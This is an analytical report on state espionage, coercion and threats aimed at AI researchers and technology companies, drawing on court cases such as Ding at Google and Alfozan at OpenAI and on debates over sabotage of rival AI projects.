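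Official warnings about AI are broader and name no individuals. *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, warns that China tries to recruit American experts in fields including AI, quantum technology and semiconductors. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers*, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, is concerned that funding shortages may lead academics to accept money from dubious sources or better-paid posts with organisations that exploit their expertise. The institute recommended publishing case studies of intercepted threats. These would help because a researcher can learn more from an account of one real recruitment attempt than from a list of hostile countries.

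**Romance** attracts more publicity than the evidence supports. TechSpot repeats a London *Times* report that Chinese and Russian operatives are seducing American technology workers. The report's sources are a consultant and former officials. One of them described a Russian operative who had married an aerospace employee, but gave no names or documents that anyone could check. An engineer in Google's AI division also reported a suspected approach in 2026, according to IANS. Other fields have documented cases. Herbig lists Donald Keyser, a US diplomat who helped a lover with what he thought was her graduate research while she was working for a foreign intelligence service. He pleaded guilty to keeping classified documents at home and making false statements.

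Exaggerating this danger also does harm, because warnings about attractive foreigners encourage colleagues to suspect women and immigrants, most of whom pose no threat. Asking what someone wants to know, and why, works equally well for a new partner, a client or an old friend.

### Threats to relatives and other means of coercion

A government can pressure an emigrant researcher without sending anyone abroad. Police can visit a parent, or a court can detain a relative on an unrelated charge. The researcher may hear about it only in a worried phone call from home. Since nothing happens in the country where the researcher works, the employer and police there are unlikely to notice.

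There is good evidence that states use relatives to control academics abroad. In 2024 Amnesty International published interviews with 32 students from China and Hong Kong at universities in Europe and North America. Almost a third said that Chinese officials had harassed their families to stop the students criticising the government. Officials can therefore find and pressure the families of people on foreign campuses, though in these cases they wanted to silence the students and did not ask anyone to steal research.

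Coercion to spy is much less well documented among researchers. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) lists threats to AI companies, including employees whose authoritarian home countries press them into spying, but gives no example of such coercion. Cases may remain secret because publicity could endanger the employees' relatives. They may also be rare, because a frightened source is less reliable than a willing one and a single report to the authorities can expose the whole operation. Employers should plan for the possibility without assuming that colleagues with family in China, Russia or Iran are already under pressure.

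An exit ban stops someone from leaving a country. In 2018 China barred two American siblings from going home, apparently to force the return of their father, a former banker wanted for fraud. It let them leave in 2021. The case did not involve research, but it shows how a short family visit can give a government leverage over someone who never made the trip. Researchers who travel home may also face exit bans.

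Debts more often give a recruiter an opening than a means of coercion. Nobody threatened Aldrich Ames over his debts, for example. Debt becomes coercive when the lender, or someone who has bought the debt, demands information in exchange for more time to repay. Even without a threat, someone close to losing their home may feel they have little choice.

Compromising material is anything a person badly wants to keep secret. John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, became a Soviet spy in the 1950s after Soviet officers photographed him with other men at a time when homosexual acts were illegal in Britain. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison in 1962. The Soviets also paid him for the information he passed to them, so even this well-known case of blackmail involved more than one motive.

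Today the compromising material might be an undeclared payment or a document that someone should never have shared, so a recruitment that began with friendship can turn into coercion. A researcher who has accepted money for a harmless report may believe it is too late to tell anyone, particularly if company rules required them to declare the payment. Kuo had this kind of hold over Fondren and Bergersen, although there is no sign that he threatened to use it. Non-punitive reporting channels can weaken such a hold if they also accept late disclosures.

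### When the pressure comes from a researcher's own state

States also use prison, travel rules and the threat of prosecution to control what their own scientists tell foreigners. Russia has recently prosecuted several specialists in hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound) for treason. In 2022, security officers arrested Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, the director of the Novosibirsk institute where both worked. Courts sentenced Maslov to 14 years in May 2024 and Shiplyuk to 15 that September, both in closed trials. Alexander Kuranov, who had run a hypersonics centre in St Petersburg, received seven years in April 2024, reportedly after cooperating with investigators.

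Maslov and Shiplyuk denied treason. Shiplyuk argued that the information at issue in his case was freely available online. After a third scientist from the institute was arrested in 2023, colleagues published an open letter defending the men. They wrote that the institute had repeatedly checked the relevant papers and talks for secret information and found none. They also said they no longer knew how to do their jobs, because the publications and international contacts expected of them could now lead to a treason charge. Outsiders cannot test either side's account because the trials were secret.

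Security officers took Dmitry Kolker, a laser physicist in the same city, from the hospital where he was being treated for advanced cancer, on suspicion of passing secrets to China. He died two days later, in July 2022. His family said that the security service had approved the lectures he gave in China. Foreign laboratories should take these cases into account when they invite Russian colleagues, because even an innocent invitation may later be used as evidence against the guest.

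Two governments competed for Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist. He disappeared in 2009 while on pilgrimage in Saudi Arabia and later turned up in the United States. In one video he claimed that American and Saudi agents had abducted him, and in another he said he was free and had come to study. American officials said he had defected willingly, and told reporters the CIA had paid him about $5 million. In July 2010 he went home to a hero's welcome. Some American officials believed he returned because of threats to his family, who had remained in Iran.

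After welcoming Amiri back, Iran imprisoned him and executed him in August 2016. A judiciary spokesman said he had given vital secrets to the enemy. It is still unclear whether he left willingly and, if he did, why he thought it would be safe to return. Even with the money and a new life in America, he still had ties to people the Iranian government could reach.

Iran has continued to execute scientists as spies. In August 2025 it hanged Rouzbeh Vadi, a nuclear scientist whom a court had convicted of giving Israel information about a colleague killed in the June war. He had written a paper with Abdolhamid Minouchehr and Ahmadreza Zolfaghari, both of whom died in Israel's attacks. State television broadcast a confession, but human rights groups said interrogators had obtained it under torture, so it is poor evidence of what he did.

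Other scientists say that Iran punished them for refusing to work for it. Iran arrested Omid Kokabee, a laser physicist studying in Texas, on a visit home in 2011 and sentenced him to ten years in prison for cooperating with a hostile government. He wrote from prison that he had turned down requests to do military research. Iran released him in 2016 after he developed cancer. Ahmadreza Djalali, a Swedish-Iranian specialist in disaster medicine, has been under sentence of death since 2017 for allegedly spying for Israel. He denies it, and says he had earlier refused a request from Iranian intelligence to spy in Europe. He was still in prison in 2025. Neither man can prove what officials asked of him in private, but their accounts are among the few in which a named researcher describes a state demanding his services.

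China has taken a less drastic approach to its AI specialists. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive and use the case in negotiations. There was no general ban, but the authorities asked those who did travel to report their plans. Soon afterwards *The Information* reported that some employees of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek could not travel freely because the company's owner was holding their passports.

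In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported a firmer restriction, saying that China had barred two founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving the country while officials reviewed its agreed sale to the American company Meta. All three newspaper reports rely largely on unnamed sources and describe different measures, so they do not establish a single national policy for AI researchers.

Governments with secrets to protect often restrict travel, and American officials considered doing so before the 1951 Copenhagen conference. None of the Chinese reports describes an official using a travel limit to make a researcher spy. But a researcher who needs permission for each trip has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the official who grants it, and may find it hard to refuse when that official asks what foreign colleagues are working on.

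## What has happened to people at AI and technology companies?

Foreign governments are probably spying on American AI companies, but prosecutors have found it hard to prove that a particular employee was working for a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage involving AI. IANS reported that an FBI official called it the first such conviction, but the judge overturned it in August. The clearest allegation that a state directed someone to target a technology company's staff concerns a person who never worked there.

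### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the data centres where Google trains and runs large AI models, including its custom chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The department does not mention model weights, so Ding apparently took know-how rather than a finished model.

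He was also building a second career in China without telling Google. Around June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was founding his own company, Zhisuan. One Zhisuan document cited experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In late 2023 he applied for a government talent plan in Shanghai. That December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

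Google detected and reported the theft, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but only about 19 months after the copying began. According to the 2024 indictment, Google's investigators questioned Ding in early December 2023 about other files, which he had uploaded while in China, and he signed a statement that he had kept no company material. They found the earlier copying at the end of that month, after learning that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. FBI agents searched his home in January 2024, as North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *Software engineer charged in AI tech theft* (2024) reported. Prosecutors also said that an intern had used Ding's identity card at the office while he was in China, so a manager who checked the entry records would have found nothing odd.

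The espionage convictions failed on the question of what Ding intended when he copied the files. Theft of trade secrets is a crime regardless of who benefits, but economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Before the trial, Ding argued that the espionage law could not apply because no government had sponsored him. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that argument, according to Courthouse News, so prosecutors did not have to find a Chinese official who had given Ding orders, but they still had to prove his intent or knowledge.

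At the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that prosecutors had no evidence he meant the documents to benefit his start-up or the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The judge rejected the argument about the start-up in June, when he refused a new trial and described "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August he accepted the argument about the government and acquitted Ding of espionage. He found that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023, months after the copying had ended, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He also saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues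 in China were connected with the government.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

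Ding is best described as a volunteer who stole to benefit his own company. Nobody has shown that a recruiter spotted him or that an official asked him for anything. His application to the talent plan suggests that government funding for AI can attract people who have already stolen something they can offer, even if the government never approaches them. An employer watching only for contact with foreign officials would probably have missed him.

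Another Google case also leaves the role of a foreign government unclear. In early 2026 a grand jury indicted three engineers for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. Prosecutors allege that they moved confidential data to unauthorised places, including Iran, according to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. Google's security systems had flagged one of the engineers in 2023. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Indictment* (2026) lists counts of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction, but not economic espionage, so convictions would not establish that Iran's government requested or received the data.

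### The recording device at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that one of its engineers, a Saudi national named Abdulrahman Alfozan, had planted it. OpenAI dismissed him and contacted the FBI, whose agents arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors have charged him only with intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character".

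Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026) describes the criminal complaint against Alfozan. Cameras showed him many times near the room where a recorder was later found, although he was not allowed to use it. He had allegedly asked an internal tool about meeting rooms and where the company's leaders worked. On 5 October he allegedly returned and looked behind the television where the recorder had been. Security staff found a similar device in a bag that, according to the complaint, he had left in another room.

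OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. But the people who met in that room discussed unreleased research, product plans and dealings with governments, and securing files would not protect those conversations.

In mid-November, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week later, one of them said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of the engineer's devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. These statements are difficult to reconcile, but both may be accurate, since engineers often have confidential material for their work and possessing it is not the same as stealing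 it. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. Prosecutors say they are still investigating what he intended to do with the audio files.

The evidence of Saudi contacts comes mainly from filings about bail. Prosecutors say that Alfozan often exchanged messages during 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI initiative in the kingdom. The filing does not allege that the royal told him to record anyone or steal information, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026). UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, summarising a report by *Fortune*, adds that he had used an internal tool to ask about OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with HUMAIN, the Saudi state AI company. This is the most suggestive detail because it links the alleged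 interest in OpenAI's meetings to Saudi Arabia, but an engineer considering a job in Saudi AI would have had his own reasons to ask about them.

The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay whatever bail the court set for Alfozan. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse said the offer looked like "a complete blank check", and on 19 October he kept Alfozan in custody because he might flee. Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* reports that Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia when he was arrested. His lawyers replied that he had been a permanent US resident since 2020, had made 20 trips to Saudi Arabia in five years and was close to becoming a citizen. The consulate's offer is weak evidence of spying, since governments also help citizens who are innocent or whose crimes they had nothing to do with.

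Tse changed his mind on 24 November and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The next day prosecutors moved to revoke his release, arguing that Alfozan's extensive communications with Saudi officials gave him a reason to leave the country. A judge was due to hear the motion on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The trial is scheduled for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

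Senior officials' statements go beyond the charge. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, announced the arrest as part of one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the case had national security implications. They may know more than prosecutors have told the court, but so far the public case is about illegal recording.

The evidence of foreign direction was stronger in an older case. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent*. Prosecutors showed that he had passed on private information about users who criticised the kingdom in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars, as Mint reported. The court sentenced him to 42 months in prison, and he appealed. His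 case involved a payment and an identifiable recipient, neither of which prosecutors have alleged against Alfozan. Saudi Arabia was interested in Twitter because of its information about users, and AI companies might attract a government for the same reason because they hold their customers' conversations with chatbots.

### Surveillance of Palantir employees

Prosecutors allege that Igor D'iu, a Russian national, watched and followed employees of a technology company in Palo Alto, California, for Russia in August and September 2026. They have not named the company, but a person familiar with the investigation told Reuters that it was Palantir, whose data-analysis software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia (The Straits Times, *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*). Palantir is not a frontier AI developer.

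According to an FBI affidavit described in Defence24's *Palantir targeted by Russian intelligence* (2026), D'iu picked out employees in a café near the office and photographed their laptop screens. He also placed a computer nearby that his contacts hoped to use to collect employees' data. The FBI has not said publicly whether his contacts obtained any. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Reuters that the attempt had failed.

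On 2 and 3 September D'iu allegedly followed two employees as they drove away from work. The second noticed the car behind her, changed her route and, when it kept following her, called the police. The driver followed her for nearly 50 km before giving up. Her description of the car and part of its registration led police to D'iu. He admitted following her, but said he had wanted to ask her on a date.

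When FBI agents searched D'iu's belongings in October, they found about $18,000 in cash and a notebook with ten addresses, at least five of them the homes of company employees. They also found profiles of at least three employees, with notes on their families, careers, strengths and weaknesses. D'iu allegedly told the FBI that the profiles came from people who had recruited him through the messaging service Telegram and told him he was working for "the motherland".

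The public evidence that Russia directed D'iu is mainly his own account, as the FBI reports it, and an agent's judgement that the methods and targets fit Russian intelligence. Prosecutors have not named a particular Russian service, and no court has tested the evidence. D'iu had previously worked at fitness clubs and tattoo parlours, according to The Insider. If the allegations are true, a state hired an amateur online, paid him in cash and risked little besides him.

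FBI agents arrested D'iu on 30 October. A grand jury indicted him on 17 November on two counts of acting and conspiring to act as a foreign agent, one count of stalking and one count of fraud involving identity documents. He was still in custody on 19 November, with a hearing due on 24 November.

The San Francisco prosecutor Craig Missakian called the operation an attempt to "target and harass" employees because their company had helped Ukraine. The operation may have been meant to frighten them, or clumsy surveillance may have done so unintentionally. The profiles resemble the assessments a recruiter makes before approaching someone, while the home addresses could be used for recruitment, threats or an attack. An employee who notices a car following her cannot tell which of these the driver intends, so her employer has to prepare for all of them.

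The FBI agent on the case compared it with that of Héctor Cabrera Fuentes, a heart researcher who worked in Singapore and whom a Florida court sentenced in 2022. Fuentes had agreed to find out where a person who had informed on the Russian government parked their car. According to the FBI's complaint, a Russian official approached him when some of his relatives were unable to leave Russia and suggested that the two of them could help each other. This is one of the few American court cases in which a state appears to have used a scientist's family to recruit him, although it wanted him for surveillance and apparently had no interest in his research.

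### Impersonation and reported honey traps

On 1 October 2026 the security company Proofpoint reported that hackers had been posing as AI experts in emails to people at think tanks, universities and other organisations. The people they impersonated included Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and, according to *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an Anthropic employee. The emails typically proposed a joint project on AI and then steered the recipient to a website that would steal their password.

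Proofpoint saw the campaign target fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, and described them as experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. The Straits Times' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal e-mails from AI experts* reported that the company took this as a sign of interest in American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone".

Proofpoint attributed the emails to a Chinese group because of the malware, the internet infrastructure and the choice of targets. The choice of targets is the weakest evidence, because other governments also want to know where American AI policy is heading. China has long denied conducting cyberespionage. One of the targets was Alex Engler, a former White House official, who felt that his invitation from "Parker" was slightly wrong. He asked others in the field about it and realised that the sender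 was an impostor. Proofpoint has not named the other targets, and it is not publicly known whether any of them gave up a password.

Evidence about in-person approaches is more limited. In December the *New York Times* described how a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division at a gym in New York. She claimed to come from a small town near where he had grown up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her to Google's security team, and someone later told him that she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account, according to IANS. This makes it more likely that he was told so, but readers still cannot tell why anyone concluded that she was probably a spy.

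A member of Google's security team also estimated that suspected honey traps, in which an agent uses romance or sex to get close to someone, had nearly doubled in a year. We don't know the numbers behind this estimate, so the rise could be from about five to ten or from about 50 to 100. Employees might also have become more alert and reported more cases, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all issued staff advice about suspicious strangers in 2026. To tell whether honey traps had increased or employees were just reporting more of them, Google would need to know how many reports it could confirm each year and how many employees had received the advice.

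The allegations about Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, are also unproven. They concern an affair between Jensen Huang, its long-time chief executive, and a business executive whom three House committee chairmen called a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset. Huang has told Congress that he does not believe she was a spy, and China's foreign ministry has called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Reuters wrote in November that Huang had resigned, but IANS still described him as chief executive on 2 December.

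### False remote hires

A state can also place workers inside a company by giving them someone else's identity. In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges over a scheme that used Americans' stolen identities to get North Korean IT workers remote jobs at more than 100 US companies. Most of these schemes seem to be aimed at earning wages, which help fund the North Korean government. But one victim in this case was a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and someone involved in the scheme gained access to files containing controlled military data.

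None of the public cases appears to involve a frontier AI developer. These companies may screen applicants better or have fewer fully remote jobs, or they may not have disclosed one. The contractor's experience suggests that a worker who took the job for the salary can become an espionage problem as soon as the employer gives them access to something valuable.

### The known cases compared

The table leaves out the Nvidia allegations, because nobody has published evidence that the woman sought any information.

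| Case | Alleged state | Means | Who noticed | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | China, but the judge found too little evidence of intent to benefit its government | Copying files | Google | Convicted of trade-secret theft, acquitted of economic espionage, appealing |
| Three engineers, Google and other companies | None charged; some data allegedly went to Iran | Copying files | Google | Indicted |
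| Alfozan, OpenAI | None charged; prosecutors cite Saudi contacts | Hidden recorder | OpenAI staff | Not-guilty plea to one recording charge; trial due in January 2027 |
| D'iu, Palantir | Russia | Watching and following employees | An employee he allegedly followed | Indicted on four counts |
| Emails to AI policy experts | China | Impersonation | Proofpoint and at least one recipient | No charges reported |
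| Google engineer at a gym | Not named | Suspected honey trap | The engineer | No charges reported |
| AI defence contractor | North Korea | False remote hire | Not public | Charges announced in 2025 |

Employers and the people approached noticed most of these cases, but that does not mean they notice most spying. Operations that nobody notices go unreported, and intelligence agencies may keep secret those they discover through their own sources. "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," Randy Watt, who runs a firm that carries out security assessments for companies, told the *Wall Street Journal* after Alfozan's arrest. He may be right that there are others, but his firm sells protection against them, and no published evidence supports his ratio.

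The cases all come from the United States, where prosecutors publish indictments. Chinese AI companies may face similar attempts by foreign services, but outsiders would probably hear much less about them. In none of the cases is a state known to have coerced an AI company employee, though coercion is especially likely to stay secret.

There is no public evidence that a state has deliberately killed or abducted anyone because of their AI research. Majid Tajan Jari, the Iranian AI expert who died in the June 2025 war, may not have been the intended target, and the circumstances of Ali Ehsanian's death in France remain unclear.

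In the best-known violent attack on an AI company's leader, someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. Nobody was hurt, and nobody has alleged that a state was involved. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man who had written about AI's risk to humanity and who allegedly then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

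## How closely do AI researchers resemble weapons scientists as targets?

AI researchers closely resemble weapons scientists as targets for a state that wants their knowledge. The resemblance is weaker for a state that wants to stop a rival, because several companies are building similar models at once, and data centres and chip supplies are more obvious points of attack than people. The two countries leading in AI both have nuclear weapons, so either would take a great risk by attacking the other's scientists.

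Two writers have asked directly whether states might treat AI researchers like weapons scientists. Rehman (2025), a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, warns in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* that China might try to abduct or harm leading AI scientists in the United States if it thought the Americans were close to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, by the law scholar Frazier (2025), was written soon after Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025 and describes AI experts as few in number and of great military value. Neither writer offers evidence that a state has planned such an attack. Both argue from nuclear history, so the strength of their warnings depends on how closely AI researchers resemble nuclear scientists.

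### The two groups compared

Weapons scientists typically work for a government and only on its weapons, as Frazier points out, while most AI experts work for private companies whose products have commercial and military uses.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons scientists | Frontier AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| People with critical knowledge | A few within a much larger programme | Unknown, but spread over several rival companies |
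| Replacement | Slow, because few outsiders can practise the work | Easier, because rivals and universities train similar people |
| Publication | Basic physics open, weapon designs secret | Much of the field open, the newest methods secret |
| Changes of employer | Rare | Frequent |
| Physical bottleneck | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Visibility | Often hidden behind a university post | Usually public |
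| What governments think is at stake | Sometimes national survival | Economic and military strength, and perhaps survival later |

It is hard to establish how many people hold the critical knowledge, because a staff list does not show which employees a company could do without. Frazier credits the progress of the Chinese developer DeepSeek to just 200 researchers, about a quarter of whom had spent time at American institutions. He reasons that the United States could have delayed the company by stopping those 50 from going home, though he does not recommend it. But the other 150 had no such background, so the same figures may show that China could train most of a leading team itself.

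Frazier also points to pay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers show how much a company will pay to get ahead of its competitors, but not that the staff are irreplaceable. Resignations are better evidence of whether a company can manage without particular people. Of the six prominent figures Frazier lists, three had co-founded OpenAI or held a senior post there before leaving, and OpenAI has remained a leading developer without them. However, people who resign can hand over their work and answer questions afterwards, so the sudden loss of several colleagues would do more damage.

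Frequent job changes spread knowledge between companies. OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files, and Elon Musk's xAI has made a similar claim against an engineer who went to OpenAI, as Mint reports. These moves cause problems for the companies, but they also mean that a secret rarely stays with one person for long.

Opinions differ on whether people or chips matter more. Rehman considers managing talent "far more consequential" than tracking chips and computing clusters. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare chips to enriched uranium and report a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. Companies that can afford the most chips can usually afford the best researchers too, so this correlation does not show that people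 are unimportant.

Skill can partly make up for missing chips, but not for missing uranium. Nuclear security has traditionally relied on "guns, gates and guards" around nuclear material, as VCDNP's *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025) describes, because a bomb cannot be made without it. A developer with too few chips can still train a weaker model, take longer or find a more efficient method.

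AI researchers are easy to find because their names are on papers, and many speak at conferences and discuss their work online. Rehman reports that China has begun developing a platform called Supermind to track millions of technology specialists and AI scientists around the world. A database of millions seems better suited to finding people to hire than to choosing a handful to attack, though Rehman finds the platform ominous.

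AI companies also employ many more foreign nationals than weapons programmes normally do. Rehman cites an estimate that Chinese universities produce about half of the world's top AI researchers and American universities about 18 per cent. A large share of staff at American developers may therefore have relatives whom another government can reach.

Political leaders in the United States, China, France and India want their countries to lead in AI, and Frazier infers that they may go to extreme lengths to hold rivals back. That is a large inference, because governments also compete fiercely over aircraft and medicines without killing each other's engineers. Israel attacked Iranian scientists because it regarded an Iranian bomb as a threat to its existence. A government would probably have to see a rival's AI as a similar threat before taking that kind of risk.

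### Why secrets make people worth recruiting

A developer can keep its model weights on a few well-guarded systems, but its researchers need its methods for their daily work, and a recruited researcher could pass on a method in conversation.

An algorithmic secret might be a better way to choose training data or to reach the same result with fewer calculations. Suppose a state learns three such methods, each cutting the computing needed to train a given model by 30 per cent. If the savings multiply, the state needs only about 34 per cent of the original computing (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so its existing chips can do the work of nearly three times as many.

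A state that cannot buy enough advanced chips has the most to gain from recruiting AI researchers, so American export controls probably make researchers more attractive to Chinese recruiters. Better protection of model weights may have the same effect. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney judged in 2025 that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. As theft gets harder, approaching researchers becomes relatively more worthwhile.

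Researchers also know which approaches failed, and the weights of a finished model would not reveal this. A rival that learns that an expensive approach failed can avoid paying to try it.

How much a state gains from targeting an AI researcher depends on what drives AI progress. If larger training runs account for nearly all of it, a rival with enough chips can catch up without spies. Unpublished ideas seem to matter to some degree, but outsiders cannot tell how much because the companies with the best evidence keep it secret.

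AI secrets also go out of date sooner than bomb designs. What Klaus Fuchs told the Soviet Union in 1945 was still useful when it tested its first bomb four years later. Few training methods are likely to stay both secret and valuable for that long, so a state would want a source who stays in the job, or a steady supply of new sources.

A state can also obtain skills by hiring people openly, which was rarely possible with weapons scientists. Where this works, the state has less need to deceive or threaten anyone. Rehman wants to stop Chinese technology groups from poaching AI experts in Silicon Valley, and would favour banning US citizens from working for Chinese AI companies. A researcher who accepts such a job breaks no law unless they bring trade secrets or breach some other restriction.

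Suspicion can also drive experts to work for a rival. Rehman cites the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech who had advised the US government on science. The United States falsely accused him of espionage and expelled him in 1955, and he later founded China's missile and space programmes. American AI companies depend heavily on Chinese-born staff and could repeat that mistake on a larger scale.

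China's researchers may receive approaches too. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, urges case officers, who recruit and run agents, to pursue AI-related targets aggressively. The article is one writer's opinion, not a statement of policy, but it is written for people who do this work.

### The argument that rivals would sabotage a dangerous project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states would disable a rival's AI project before it could give that rival control over everyone else. They are concerned about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system might give its developers' country overwhelming military power if they could control it, or endanger everyone if they could not. Other states would feel threatened in either case and would act first. Governments that understood this would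 refrain from seeking dominance. The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly severe steps a state could take against a rival's AI project: espionage, hidden sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and wider hostilities. According to the paper, physical attacks are probably unnecessary because large training projects are vulnerable to quieter methods.

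Hendrycks and colleagues mention people twice in this argument. They suggest that "well-placed or extorted insiders" could tamper with model weights, training data or chip factories, and that states could collect information on the professional activities of scientists at AI developers. Extortion is a form of coercion, so on this account states would threaten employees early on, while still trying to hide their actions.

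The ladder does not include killing, abducting or openly intimidating researchers, and the authors do not explain why. They may think targeting researchers would achieve less than disabling machines, or they may not have wanted to suggest it. They do recommend building data centres far from cities to keep the population out of the crossfire.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that this would deter anyone. They list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and find that AI clearly fails four and may fail the other three. For example, a missile launch is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual and partly hidden, so it is unclear what would justify an attack. Companies could rebuild a destroyed data centre or train elsewhere. The attacker would also risk a much larger conflict, since a 2018 US policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A state that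 had fallen behind might prefer to steal the leading model. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, is mainly about hidden progress.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that critics have taken the nuclear parallel too literally. MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on retaliating afterwards, so it can work even if nobody knows who was responsible. As a clear threshold, they propose that sabotage would be justified once a huge fleet of AI systems is building the next generation without human help. They say that, under most projections, rivals would then have months or years to respond.

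They liken this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. The comparison is awkward because the ladder includes no attacks on people, while Israel's campaign against the same programme killed scientists as well as destroying equipment.

The critics seem right that AI sabotage would be a much less reliable deterrent than nuclear retaliation, but that does little to protect employees. Governments that believe sabotage works may look for insiders to carry it out, and they are more likely to go ahead if the threat of sabotage has failed to deter anyone.

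For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked a national strategy to deter state theft or sabotage of AI assets as the most important priority. None of their top ten priorities deals specifically with staff safety, although the wider agenda includes vetting staff.

### Would a state attack AI researchers?

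Rehman is concerned mainly because a few talented individuals have often had a large effect on technology, and governments know it. He adds that some of the Iranian scientists also did civilian work, which did not protect them, and he expects governments to feel less restraint as the line between civilian and military AI fades. He thinks American officials might also consider such methods if a hostile power were clearly ahead.

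The history he relies on is mixed. He begins with the American plan to shoot Werner Heisenberg if a German bomb seemed close, but Germany was far from building one, so killing Heisenberg would have achieved almost nothing. Operation Paperclip, which brought more than 1,600 German specialists to the United States after the war, is stronger evidence that individuals matter, although it is an example of a state acquiring expertise.

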